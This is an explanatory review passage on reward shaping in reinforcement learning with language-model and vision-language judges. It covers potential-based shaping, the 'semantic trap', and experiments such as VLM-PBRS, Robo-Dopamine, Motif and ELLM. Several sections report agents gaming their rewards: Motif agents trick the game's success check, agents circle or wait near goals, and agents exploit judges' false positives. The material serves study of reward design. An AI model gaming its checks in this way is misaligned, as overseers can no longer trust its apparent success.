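In a method like RL-VLM-F, the reward network keeps learning while the agent trains, so the potential of a state changes over time. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that policy invariance can still hold. Their proof only requires that the number added when the agent arrives in a state equal the number subtracted when it leaves, so that the two cancel. They no longer cancel if an update in between changes the state's potential from 0.3 to 0.5 and the new value is subtracted. A program that stores past experience can avoid such mismatches by recalculating all its stored rewards after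 every update. According to Grześ, the conditions for using changing potentials are mild, and his rule about endings applies to them unchanged.

The original theorem also assumes that the score depends only on the current state, but many auxiliary rewards depend on more than that. MineCLIP scores the last few frames of play, and a novelty bonus depends on everything the agent has seen before. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) addresses rewards like the novelty bonus, which encourage an agent to explore for its own sake. Its method, PBIM, converts such a reward into a potential-based form without changing the set of optimal policies. In two small grid worlds, Cliff Walking and MiniGrid DoorKey, PBIM kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

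Such a conversion is possible because the proof uses only the sequence of scores, not the method of calculating them. For example, the agent's potential can be the sum of its bonuses so far. With γ = 1, an agent that has collected bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a potential of 0.6, and since the last potential must be zero, the final step gives it a penalty of 0.6. The bonuses still draw the agent into unfamiliar areas, but the penalty cancels them out at the end. The drawback is that the agent has to learn to connect this penalty with bonuses it received much earlier.

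When a judge such as GVL scores a complete video afterwards, the opening frame's score, Φ(s₀), may depend on what happens later in the video. Φ(s₀) is then no longer the same for every policy, and subtracting it can change their ranking. Fixing the opening score at zero prevents this.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Policy invariance guarantees only that the added signal doesn't change which policies are best. An agent may still fail to find one of them, or may learn no faster than it would have without the judge.

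Before the agent first reaches the goal, potential-based rewards give it no lasting reason to prefer one policy over another. The environment reward is still zero, so by the telescoping sum every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀). The guidance works only because the agent has not yet learned this. A step towards higher potential brings an immediate reward, and the agent takes time to learn that the gain will not last. Potential-based shaping therefore acts like an initial guess about which states are valuable, which the agent corrects with experience. A good guess leads it to the goal sooner. If a bad guess sends it elsewhere first and training stops before it recovers, the final policy can be worse than one trained without shaping.

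Ng and colleagues identified the ideal Φ as V*, where V*(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s. With this choice, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows V* before training, since knowing it amounts to having solved the task, but an approximation may be good enough.

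In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid and lost one point per step. Each attempted move succeeded with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the points the agent still had to lose. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number already collected. A judge model's estimate of progress plays the same role, without anyone having to work out a formula for each task.

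Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the environment reward, such as the one in the boat race where the agent circled to hit the same three targets. Some methods, such as the World Potential Model, deliberately give up the theorem's guarantee of invariance.

### Turning a small judge's preferences into a potential

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies the theorem using a vision-language model. Its method, VLM-PBRS, follows the same cycle as RL-VLM-F but uses the reward network's score as a potential. The agent first explores without guidance for 10,000 steps. After that, the vision-language model compares a new batch of 20 image pairs every 4,000 steps, and the agent trains on the environment reward plus F.

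A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 labels. When Müller and Kudenko varied the batch size, five labels per batch gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

The program converts the network's scores into potentials with the formula

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(score of s)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the episode ends in s, the potential is zero instead. The sigmoid fixes the scale of the scores, which the comparisons leave open. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. Consider what would happen otherwise in a task that ends at the goal. The last step earns 1 − Φ(s), so from a state with a potential of 3, reaching the goal would earn −2. The theorem would still hold, because the agent would have gained the potential earlier, but its first success would look like a costly mistake.

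Wrong labels cannot change which policy is best, so Müller and Kudenko could use a judge that needs less compute. They used two open models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion, each of which runs on a single graphics card. They also made only one call per comparison, while RL-VLM-F makes two.

They trained agents on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. Four were from Meta-World: pressing a button and opening a window, a drawer and a door. The other three were opening a microwave, turning a burner knob and flipping a light switch in Franka Kitchen, where the arm works among many distracting objects. The environment reward was 1 for every step the object spent in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Each method had five training runs per task. Agents with the environment reward alone either found the goal by chance and then learned quickly, or never found it and ended with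 a return of zero.

VLM-PBRS improved on the environment reward in all seven tasks. On the button and window tasks, every run came close to the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. On the button task, agents learned faster than with a hand-designed reward based on exact object positions. They learned the kitchen tasks more slowly and less reliably.

Müller and Kudenko also added RL-VLM-F's score directly to the environment reward. This helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning good policies on the button, burner and light switch tasks. The two methods used the same kind of judge, so the form of the reward probably accounts for much of the difference, though a smaller weight on the direct score might have avoided some of the damage.

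The judges were not very accurate. Müller and Kudenko collected 100 images per task from expert runs and had the judge compare every image with every other, in both orders. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The judge was right 75% of the time for the microwave, 70% for the burner, 60% for the light switch, 59% for the button, 55% for the window, and 48% for the door and the drawer, which is no better than chance. Ovis2 was also biased towards the second image, choosing it in at least 80% of comparisons on every Meta-World task.

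The study's largest success came with a label accuracy of 59%, while progress was slower in the harder kitchen environment, where accuracy was 70%. Label accuracy alone therefore appears to be a poor predictor of how much a judge will help. The test images also came from experts, so the judge may have been more or less accurate on the clumsy behaviour it had to label during training.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge on the door task with a program that had the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. They trained 20 agents at each level. Agents learned faster with higher accuracy, and the benefit was clear from about 60% upwards. Below 50%, agents did worse early on than with the environment reward alone, because the potential steered them away from the handle, but they later recovered. Even when every label was wrong, agents learned to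 open the door and by the end outperformed those trained on the environment reward alone.

The theorem gives reason to expect the recovery but not the final advantage, because a potential that points away from the goal contains no useful guidance for reaching it. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the signal made agents explore more efficiently, even when it pointed the wrong way. One possible reason is that potential-based rewards discourage standing still. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of 0.9 loses 0.009 per step. If so, some of the benefit on the other tasks may also have come from extra movement rather than from any information the judge provided about doors or microwaves.

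The scale of the rewards also made recovery easier. An agent that holds the door open for most of a 500-step episode collects a discounted return of several dozen points, while the potential never exceeds 0.9, so the environment reward quickly dominates after the first success. A task that gives a reward of 1 only once, at the end, would be a harder test. Müller and Kudenko also note that the shaped rewards change with every update of the network, which may slow learning even though the optimal policies stay the same.

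### The missing discount factor and the "semantic trap"

A natural way to reward progress is to pay the agent for each increase in the judge's score, Φ(s') − Φ(s), and charge it for each decrease. This looks almost identical to the potential-based form, but the factor γ is missing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that the omission changes what the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent still discounts later rewards, the sum over an endless episode is

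−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The bracketed term rewards the agent for time spent in states with a high score. Tan and colleagues call this the *semantic trap*, because an agent can earn a high reward by reaching a state where the task looks nearly finished and staying there.

The trap matters most when finishing is risky. Suppose a robot holds a plug just above a socket, at a progress of 0.8. One attempt in four to insert the plug succeeds and earns the goal reward of 1. In the other three, the plug falls and progress drops to 0.3 for good. Under the environment reward, an attempt earns 0.25 on average and waiting earns 0, so the robot should try. If the plain difference in progress is added to that reward, a success earns 1 + 0.2 and a failure earns −0.5, for an average of 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.075. Waiting still earns 0, so the robot learns to hold the plug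 above the socket forever. The correct form sets the potential to zero at the end, so attempting earns −0.55 on average and waiting earns −0.8, which restores the advantage of 0.25.

Circling can again earn the agent extra reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves from a potential of 0 to 0.8 and straight back gains 0.8 now and loses 0.8 one step later, when it counts for only 0.72, so each round trip has a net gain of 0.08. The potential-based form reduces the initial gain to 0.72, which makes the net gain zero.

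Tan and colleagues combined the correct form with a judge that estimates progress, trained on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. The judge uses images from several cameras before and after a movement, plus reference images of the start and goal, to estimate the change as a share of the progress that remained. For example, a movement from 40% to 70% progress counts as 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining 60%. It measures a setback as a share of the progress made so far. The potential is the average of three estimates, one built up step by step, one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal. A single human demonstration adapts the judge to each new task.

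In simulation, agents trained with this potential had a similar success rate to agents with only a sparse reward (81.0% compared with 79.9%), but the agents with the potential needed 395 practice attempts instead of 560 to get most of the way to that level. This is the result one would hope for from a reward that speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy. On eight tasks with real robots, such as fitting a cap on a pen and inserting a block onto pegs, success rose from 68.0% to 95.2%. The theorem does not predict a higher final success rate. The rate probably rose because training on a physical robot stops long before the agent reaches its optimum, so an agent that learns faster has a better policy when training ends.

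The researchers also tested the reward without the invariant form on three of the real tasks, and success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. Robots learned to reach states that were good enough and then stopped making progress, as the analysis of the trap predicts. Skipping the demonstration that adapts the judge to the task reduced success only to 63.2%, so in this experiment the way the signal entered the reward mattered more than fine-tuning the judge.

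The guarantee in *Robo-Dopamine* is weaker than it looks because the goal reward also comes from the judge. To avoid having a person watch the robot, Tan and colleagues give the reward of 1 as soon as estimated progress reaches 0.95. Policy invariance then preserves the best policy for reaching what the judge considers success. If the judge mistakes near misses for successes, that policy may well be to produce near misses. In a separate test, the judge correctly sorted 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5, but an agent could learn to exploit the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard that gives less weight to an estimate when the progress measured from the start disagrees with the progress measured from the goal.

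The proof also covers only episodes that never end, whereas real training episodes do, and the paper does not mention setting the last potential to zero. If an episode stops at a time limit with the progress estimate at 0.9, the leftover term adds a discounted 0.9 to the robot's return, rewarding it for having nearly finished.

### CLIP similarity as a potential

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use a much cheaper judge. They return to CLIP and score an image by how well it matches a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", with a deduction for resembling the first image of the episode:

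Φ(s) = 0.7 × similarity to the goal sentence − 0.3 × similarity to the first image

The deduction encourages the agent to change something about the scene. CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds when a vision-language model wrote a description first.

The researchers checked this score on images from six successful attempts, taken 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of the way through. The score should rise from each image to the next, and it did in 13 of the 18 steps. It rose at every step in only two attempts, but it was higher at the end than at the start in all six. Small objects caused the most trouble. In a peg-insertion task, the peg was about 7 pixels long in the image CLIP received.

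Zhang and colleagues describe Φ as a potential function, but the reward they calculate from it does not have the potential-based form. It is

base + β × σ(Φ) × (1 + ΔΦ)

The base can be Φ itself or the difference between the current and previous Φ. Using Φ itself at every step is the direct addition that made waiting beside the goal worth 2.0. The plain difference lacks the factor γ and leads to the semantic trap. The rest of the formula is a completion bonus, where σ is a sigmoid that rises as Φ approaches a threshold, ΔΦ is any increase since the last step, and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent receives this bonus at every step, and it is never subtracted later. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1 for an agent that waits for ever, as much as finishing a task with a goal reward of 1.

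The bonus may have been very small in practice, which would lower the risk but not remove it. Zhang and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.7, but Φ cannot reach 0.7 if the current image has any positive similarity to the first one.

Their training results provide little evidence about this risk, because they added the signal to a detailed hand-written reward rather than a sparse one. They reported faster learning and higher success for a four-legged robot walking to a target. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward outside the potential-based form can change which behaviour is best in some tasks, but it does not necessarily do so in this one.

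The CLIP score could serve unchanged as a potential, Φ. Zhang and colleagues would need to use it in the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), set Φ to zero where an episode ends, and drop the completion bonus. A wrong score, like those in 5 of the 18 steps they checked, could still slow the agent down but could no longer make an unfinished task the best outcome.

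## How much faster agents learn, and why

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies, but it doesn't determine how soon an agent finds one. An auxiliary reward can speed up learning by shortening the wait between an action and a reward that reflects how good the action was, and by reducing the number of states the agent needs to visit. Theorists have worked out both effects for scores whose errors are known or bounded. Language models come without such bounds, yet rewards based on them have produced large gains in several games.

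### Shortening the wait for feedback

Suppose an agent picks up a key and earns its only reward 50 steps later, behind a locked door. It has to learn which of those 50 actions mattered, a problem called *credit assignment*. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) states that the experience an agent needs grows with at least the square of the *horizon*, the number of steps over which rewards matter. Halving the horizon could therefore cut the experience needed to a quarter.

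Their method, HuRL, shortens the horizon with the help of a *heuristic* h(s), a guess at V*(s), the highest return obtainable from state s. It changes the reward for moving from s to s' to

r + (1 − m)γh(s')

and lowers the discount factor from γ to mγ. The mixing coefficient m lies between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the agent faces the original task. At m = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, and setting m to 0.95 reduces this to about 17. HuRL raises m during training, so the agent depends on the heuristic early on and on its own experience later.

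Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between the best possible return and the return of the agent's policy π has two parts:

V* − V^π = regret + bias

Regret is the loss from not yet having found the best policy for the shortened task. Bias is the loss from solving the shortened task instead of the original one. A small m makes regret easier to reduce but lets a bad heuristic h do more damage. If h equals V*, the bias is zero at every m. Adding the same number to every value of h changes neither regret nor bias. This is useful when h comes from scores fitted to paired comparisons, because the comparisons don't determine a zero point.

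In a simulated reaching task with a sparse reward, Cheng and colleagues based h on the distance between the robot's arm and its target. HuRL learned the task quickly. SAC, the standard algorithm it built on, did poorly both with the environment reward alone and with the same heuristic added in potential-based form. On four tasks with denser rewards, they fitted h to recorded attempts. HuRL again learned faster overall, although the gain was minor on one task and the agent may have settled on a worse policy on another. A control version with h = 0, which shortened the horizon without adding information, brought no improvement. Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule for m separately for each task, so some of HuRL's advantage may come from the extra tuning.

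The potential-based version gave the agent the same information but kept the original discount factor. Even if Φ equals V*, so that the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead, a standard algorithm keeps exploring to work out long-term consequences. Cheng and colleagues also point out that shaping changes the scale of the rewards, and SAC is sensitive to that scale. VLM-PBRS sped up learning on seven robot-arm tasks, so the potential-based form can work, but a good potential doesn't guarantee faster learning.

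### Why overestimates do more harm

Bias can be large even if the heuristic is nearly right. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.95, the general bound that Cheng and colleagues derive allows a loss of up to 35 times the heuristic's largest error. They obtain a better result for *pessimistic* heuristics, which never put a state's value above V*(s). Their exact condition is somewhat stricter:

max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected h(s')] ≥ h(s)

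In every state, some action must have an immediate reward and discounted next score that add up to at least the current score. A state therefore can't score high unless some action there leads to a large reward or another high score. If this condition holds everywhere, only underestimates along the best route add to the bound on the bias, so scores elsewhere can be far too low without increasing the bound.

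Take an agent at a fork, with γ = 0.9. Going right brings it next to the goal, where one more step earns 1 and ends the episode. Going left leads to a dead end where it stays forever and earns nothing. The heuristic gives the state next to the goal a score of 0.3, well below its true value of 1. If the dead end correctly scores 0, the agent goes right at every m, despite the underestimate. If the heuristic mistakenly gives the dead end 0.8, the returns in the shortened task are:

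| Mixing coefficient m | Going right, to the goal | Going left, to the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The agent chooses the dead end until m is high enough for the real reward to outweigh the mistake. This is why HuRL phases the heuristic out.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) applies this analysis to vision-language models. Overestimating a single state can break the condition, even if every later state is scored conservatively. False positive rewards therefore increase the bias, while the upper bound on the bias still holds when the model misses successes. A pretrained model is not guaranteed to be pessimistic, and an agent that seeks high scores will tend to find the states that the model scores too high.

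### Narrowing the search

Even a good exploration algorithm may have to visit every state if it has no hint of where the goal is. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) calculated how much of this exploration a rough guess at V* can save. They started from UCBVI, which gives each action a novelty bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats the action. Their version also receives a score Ṽ(s) and a factor β such that the true value V*(s) is never more than βṼ(s).

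The algorithm uses the score to scale the novelty bonus, so it explores unpromising states less. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). If a state scores 0.2 and β is 1.5, its true value is at most 0.3. An agent that can get 0.5 by another route can soon stop visiting that state and any others reachable only through it.

Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the total return the agent loses while learning. The main term grows with the square root of the number of states the score could not rule out, instead of all states as in the usual bound. If the score rules out three-quarters of the states, this term halves. The bound also replaces one factor of the episode length with β times the largest score, which helps when the attainable return is small compared with the number of steps.

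The researchers tested the algorithm in small mazes against ordinary UCBVI, which explores using a novelty bonus. In one maze, the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the left end. UCBVI explored both directions, while the shaped version largely avoided the right half. The gain was much smaller in a maze with a single corridor from the start to the goal, since there was little to rule out. The researchers made their scores by multiplying the true V* by random factors. Moderate errors did little harm, but large ones slowed the agent considerably where only a few paths led to the goal.

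Underestimates are more dangerous here than in HuRL. If βṼ falls below the true value of a state on the best route, the cap can make the algorithm abandon that route. HuRL adds the score as a reward, so an underestimate only reduces the agent's reward for reaching that state. Whether underestimates or overestimates are safer therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the scores.

### Motif and the messages in NetHack

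NetHack is a hard test for both mechanisms because episodes last thousands of steps and most of what an agent can do is useless. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used the short messages that the game prints on 10 to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." The messages served as captions, so the judge never had to interpret the screen.

The method has three stages:

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, received pairs of messages from recorded games. The prompt asked it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the better one, or neither.
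2. The researchers fitted a small reward network to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, using about 500,000 pairs. The network read only the message.
3. An agent played the game and trained on a weighted sum of the network's reward and the game's reward. The language model took no part in this stage.

Before adding the network's reward, the program set low scores to zero, which removed some of the noise from unreliable preferences. It also divided each reward by the number of times the message had appeared in the episode, raised to a power. If the power is 1, the fourth "The door opens." brings a quarter of the reward of the first, so the agent gains little from repeatedly opening and closing the same door. This division makes Motif partly a novelty bonus, weighted towards events the language model rates as useful.

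Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif with the game's reward alone and with the game's reward plus RND, an established novelty bonus. When the task was to maximise the game score, RND helped little. Agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than agents trained directly on the score, and agents trained on both rewards scored highest and learned faster. The score is already a fairly dense reward, so Motif did more than make up for a missing signal. Agents trained on the score alone hurried down the dungeon and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone survived longer and killed more monsters, and agents trained on both rewards used those skills to go deeper.

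In the other tasks, the game gave 50 points for reaching a particular place and nothing before that. On the easiest task, reaching the dungeon's second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate. When the goal was the third or fourth level, agents with the game's reward alone never succeeded, nor did agents with RND, while Motif made substantial progress. Motif also reached a success rate of about 30% at finding a character called the oracle, though largely by tricking the game's check for success.

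The Motif paper attributes these results to easier credit assignment. A novelty bonus rewards the agent once it enters an unfamiliar room, and the agent must then learn that opening the door made this possible. Motif can reward opening the door itself, because the language model has learned that doors usually lead somewhere. Its reward therefore resembles an estimate of V*, much like the heuristic in HuRL. This explanation fits the agents' observed behaviour, but the paper has no experiment that separates easier credit assignment from better exploration.

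The language model's knowledge mattered. On the third-level task, success rose as the Llama 2 model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The standard prompt told the model to prefer killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Agents did well without this hint but scored noticeably higher with it.

The recorded games required additional training. They came from ten runs of a billion steps each, in which agents learned to maximise the game score. The recordings contained no actions or rewards, but anyone starting on a new game would need another source of varied play for the judge to compare.

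### Rewarding the goals a language model suggests

A language model can also propose what the agent should do next. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents ELLM, a method in which the model receives a text description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as chopping a tree when one is in view. A separate program describes in words what the agent's action achieved. If the description is similar enough to a suggested goal, the agent receives a reward equal to the similarity. The agent can earn this reward only once per goal in each episode, a limit the researchers found essential.

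In the first phase of training, ELLM agents played Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with no environment reward. They unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents trained with any of three novelty rewards, including RND, averaged fewer than 3, and agents trained with a hand-coded reward for sensible goals averaged about 9. The language model's common sense therefore closed about half of the gap between the novelty rewards and the hand-coded reward.

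About 65% of the model's suggestions were sensible and achievable, and most of the others made no sense or did not fit the situation. They never included making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm carries a similar risk, because a score that is too low can close off the best route.

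Du and colleagues then tested whether this first phase helped with seven specific tasks. Continuing to train the same policy worked badly for every method. Training a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old policy worked better. ELLM did best on average and was the only method with some success on every task, although results varied widely between training runs.

These results relied on a favourable setting. In Crafter, the descriptions of the scene and each action's result came from the simulator's internal state, and the agent received the scene description along with the image. The researchers also increased the damage the agent did to enemies and halved the wood needed for a table. These changes applied to all methods, so they do not explain ELLM's lead, but they make the absolute numbers less informative.

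Du and colleagues gave the agent more actions than the original Crafter game does. Crafter normally has one all-purpose action for eating or attacking, depending on what is in front of the agent. They replaced it with specific combinations of verbs and nouns, many of them pointless. This gave the language model more bad options to rule out and probably increased its advantage over novelty rewards. Each combination was still a single action, so the agent never had to learn the movements involved.

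In a second environment, Housekeep, a simulated robot moved and turned step by step to put household objects where they belong. The researchers used only four scenes, each with one room and five misplaced objects, and gave the system a sensor that identified every object in view. During the first phase, ELLM beat the novelty rewards in three of the four scenes. Success was much higher in the two scenes where the language model recognised over 85% of the correct places than in the two where it recognised 50% and 67%.

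In another test in Crafter, a captioning model trained on about 1,700 examples described results in place of the simulator. It often reported achievements that had not happened, so the agents unlocked fewer achievements, but they still did fairly well.

### Plans and general knowledge as potentials

Unlike Motif and ELLM, *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) uses potential-based rewards. It builds the potentials from plans generated by language models. For long tasks, the plan was a list of subgoals, such as picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. A state's potential was the number of subgoals the agent had achieved, and the reward was the increase in that number. For short tasks, the plan was a complete sequence of moves, and the potential rewarded the agent for following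 it.

The models were poor at planning individual moves. Four language models were tested in three small grid worlds, and only two of the 12 pairings of model and world produced a working plan, both in an empty room. The researchers then added a verifier, a program with the environment's rules built in, which rejected impossible moves until the model produced a possible one. This helped in several cases, but in a room with a key and a locked door only GPT-3.5 produced a working plan. Some of the guidance in the final reward therefore came from the rules built into the verifier.

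All comparisons are with agents trained on the environment reward alone. With complete plans, agents learned much faster in the room with the locked door and somewhat faster in a room with lava. They learned no faster in the empty room, presumably because an agent can find the goal there by wandering around. Incomplete sequences of moves did not help, but incomplete lists of subgoals helped on the three longer tasks, even when they covered only one of four or five subgoals. A correct first subgoal is useful even if the rest of the plan is missing, while a sequence of moves that stops halfway may not get the agent anywhere useful.

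Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) made a more demanding comparison in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*. They showed a language model descriptions of exploratory play, without naming a task, and had it write a scoring program, compare stretches of play or suggest goals. They then turned each type of response into potentials. The baselines were RND, another novelty bonus called NovelD, and two methods that measure novelty using text descriptions.

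Agents with the language model's potentials generally learned faster than all four baselines at finding objects in a grid world. They also did better on most tasks in Crafter, where scoring programs could not be used because the input was an image. The grid world had 20 to 30 squares per side instead of the usual 5 to 8, because the original tasks were too easy for the novelty methods. As the grid grew, most baselines became much worse, while agents with the potentials still learned quickly. Longer routes delay the reward and allow more wrong turns, so this pattern is expected if the potentials help with both problems.

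The three methods differed in how much they depended on the language model. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 hurt the scoring programs most. The smallest Llama 2 model could not write a valid scoring program, but its preferences and suggested goals worked almost as well as GPT-4's. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues could even base the potentials on recordings of random play, but random play provided much less useful material for making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter.

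### Conditions the gains share

The gains were largest where agents rarely reached the goal by chance. Motif's clearest advantage over the novelty bonus was on the deeper levels of NetHack, and the plans from Bhambri and colleagues helped most when the agent had to unlock a door. There is less time to save where a sparse reward already works. In the simulated tasks of *Robo-Dopamine*, for example, a judge's potential saved about 30% of the practice attempts.

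In the language-model experiments, the judge also received mostly accurate descriptions of events. NetHack prints them, and in the other environments they came largely from the simulator. The tasks followed rules that people often write about, such as using keys to open doors. Du and colleagues expect much less benefit where common sense is irrelevant or hard to put into words, as in fine manipulation. However, VLM-PBRS did help with robot-arm tasks.

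The methods based on language models also limited the reward an agent could collect by repeating itself. Motif reduced the reward for repeated messages, ELLM rewarded each goal once per episode, and Bhambri et al. and Zhang et al. rewarded changes in a potential. Without such limits, an agent might learn to collect the auxiliary reward quickly and get no closer to finishing the task.

How impressive a gain is depends on the baseline. An agent may outperform one trained on a sparse reward simply because the extra signal keeps it moving, as happened with robot-arm agents trained on entirely wrong labels. Comparison with a novelty bonus is a better test of whether the judge's knowledge matters. Motif, ELLM and the potentials from Zhang and colleagues mostly beat novelty bonuses, but in at least one other comparison, a judge's rewards did worse. Comparisons with hand-written dense rewards are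 rarer. VLM-PBRS beat one on a button-pressing task, but in Crafter, agents trained with ELLM unlocked only about two-thirds as many achievements as agents trained with the hand-coded reward.

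## When the model rewards failure as success

In most of the experiments where language models sped up learning, the judge received an accurate text description of what had happened. A judge that works from images has to recognise events itself, and it can reward a failure (a *false positive*) or miss a real success (a *false negative*). False positives usually do far more damage, because the agent changes its behaviour to collect more of them.

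### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has to reach the key, and a judge adds a reward of 1 whenever it detects success. The judge's only error is to count a fall from a particular ledge as reaching the key. In 1,000 episodes of random play, the agent reaches the key once and falls from that ledge ten times. The judge is right about 990 of the episodes, an accuracy of 99%, but ten of the 11 rewards it gives are for falling.

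The learning algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely, so the agent starts to fall more often. Once it falls in half of its episodes, the judge is wrong half the time, although the judge has not changed. The environment reward may not prevent this. If it adds another 1 for reaching the key, the single success receives a total of 2, while the ten falls receive a total of 10. Reaching the key is still the best result in any one episode, but an agent that usually falls has few chances to learn this.

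If a judge never rewards a fall but misses half of the successes, the agent receives the extra reward about once in 2,000 episodes instead of once in 1,000. Learning takes longer, but the agent receives the extra reward only for reaching the key. Even if the judge misses every success, the agent still has the environment reward.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* reaches the same conclusion from the theory of pessimistic heuristics. It also warns that errors can accumulate, because an agent drawn to one overrated state may come across others it would otherwise never have visited. The paper finds no simple upper limit on the resulting loss. Potential-based shaping would limit the damage by subtracting the reward for a fall when the episode ends. The experiments below lacked this protection because the researchers either added the judges' scores directly to the reward or used them as the whole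 reward.

### Simulated judges with known errors

Real judges make both kinds of mistake at once, so the effects are hard to separate. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* therefore includes an experiment with simulated judges, programs that read the agent's position from the game. The task covered three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and ended at a particular door. Written instructions described the route, and the judges rewarded the agent for reaching the places on it.

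An accurate judge rewarded the agent only for reaching the exact places in the right order. A lenient judge also gave a small reward whenever the agent came within a certain distance of the next place. An order-blind judge rewarded the agent for reaching the places in any order. The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, and most also received RND, the novelty bonus that Motif was compared with. The learning score below is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so it is higher for agents that earn more reward and start earning it earlier.

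| Rewards added to the environment reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All runs failed | 0% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Accurate judge | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and accurate judge | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and lenient judge | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and order-blind judge | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Agents with only a novelty bonus, which is equivalent to adding a judge that misses everything, succeeded every time. Adding a judge with false positives to the same bonus made them significantly worse. With the lenient judge, a fall could carry the agent close enough to a target to earn the small reward, and agents visited such dead ends more often. With the order-blind judge, agents kept walking left to the door for the last instruction's reward without first fetching the key that opens it. Following all the instructions would still have earned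 them the highest total, but they were stuck on an easy reward near the start, and the novelty bonus did not get them away from it.

The accurate judge raised the learning score only from 0.550 to 0.608, which is within the variation between runs. Used alone, it led to slower learning than the novelty bonus did. Even a judge that checks instructions perfectly is limited by the quality of those instructions. Here they sent the agent down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while agents exploring for novelty discovered that they could jump straight to a rope.

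In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of errors. One simulated judge gave no reward at a certain percentage of the places it should have rewarded, while another added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The extra rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones. However, the percentages aren't comparable, because ignoring 20% of a short list of places removes a few rewards, while covering 20% of the map creates a great many false ones. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the difference but provides little evidence of its size.

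### What CLIP-type judges reward by mistake

The researchers then used two real judges, both built on CLIP. One followed an earlier method called Pixl2R and compared the latest frame with the current instruction. The other, a variant of ELLM, compared a short run of recent frames with instructions written in advance. To adapt CLIP to the games' simple graphics, the researchers fine-tuned it on pairs of expert play and matching text, with 80,000 pairs for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

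Before training any agents, they tested whether the judges could detect a mismatch. They took pairs of clips and instructions that belonged together and altered one side:

- **Reversed:** they played the clip backwards, so that an agent climbing down a ladder appeared to climb up it.
- **Negated:** they changed "do" to "do not do" in the instruction.
- **Reordered:** they joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order of the clips or of the instructions.
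- **Truncated:** they joined two pairs and then removed one of the clips or one of the instructions.

Most of these pairs should have scored low, but the scores stayed high even though the researchers had included similar altered pairs as negative examples in the fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the way embeddings represent meaning. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings can be close despite the very different results. Embeddings are also worse at capturing the order of actions than at capturing which actions occur. A judge that relies on embeddings may therefore give a high score to a worker who starts repairing a machine before switching it off.

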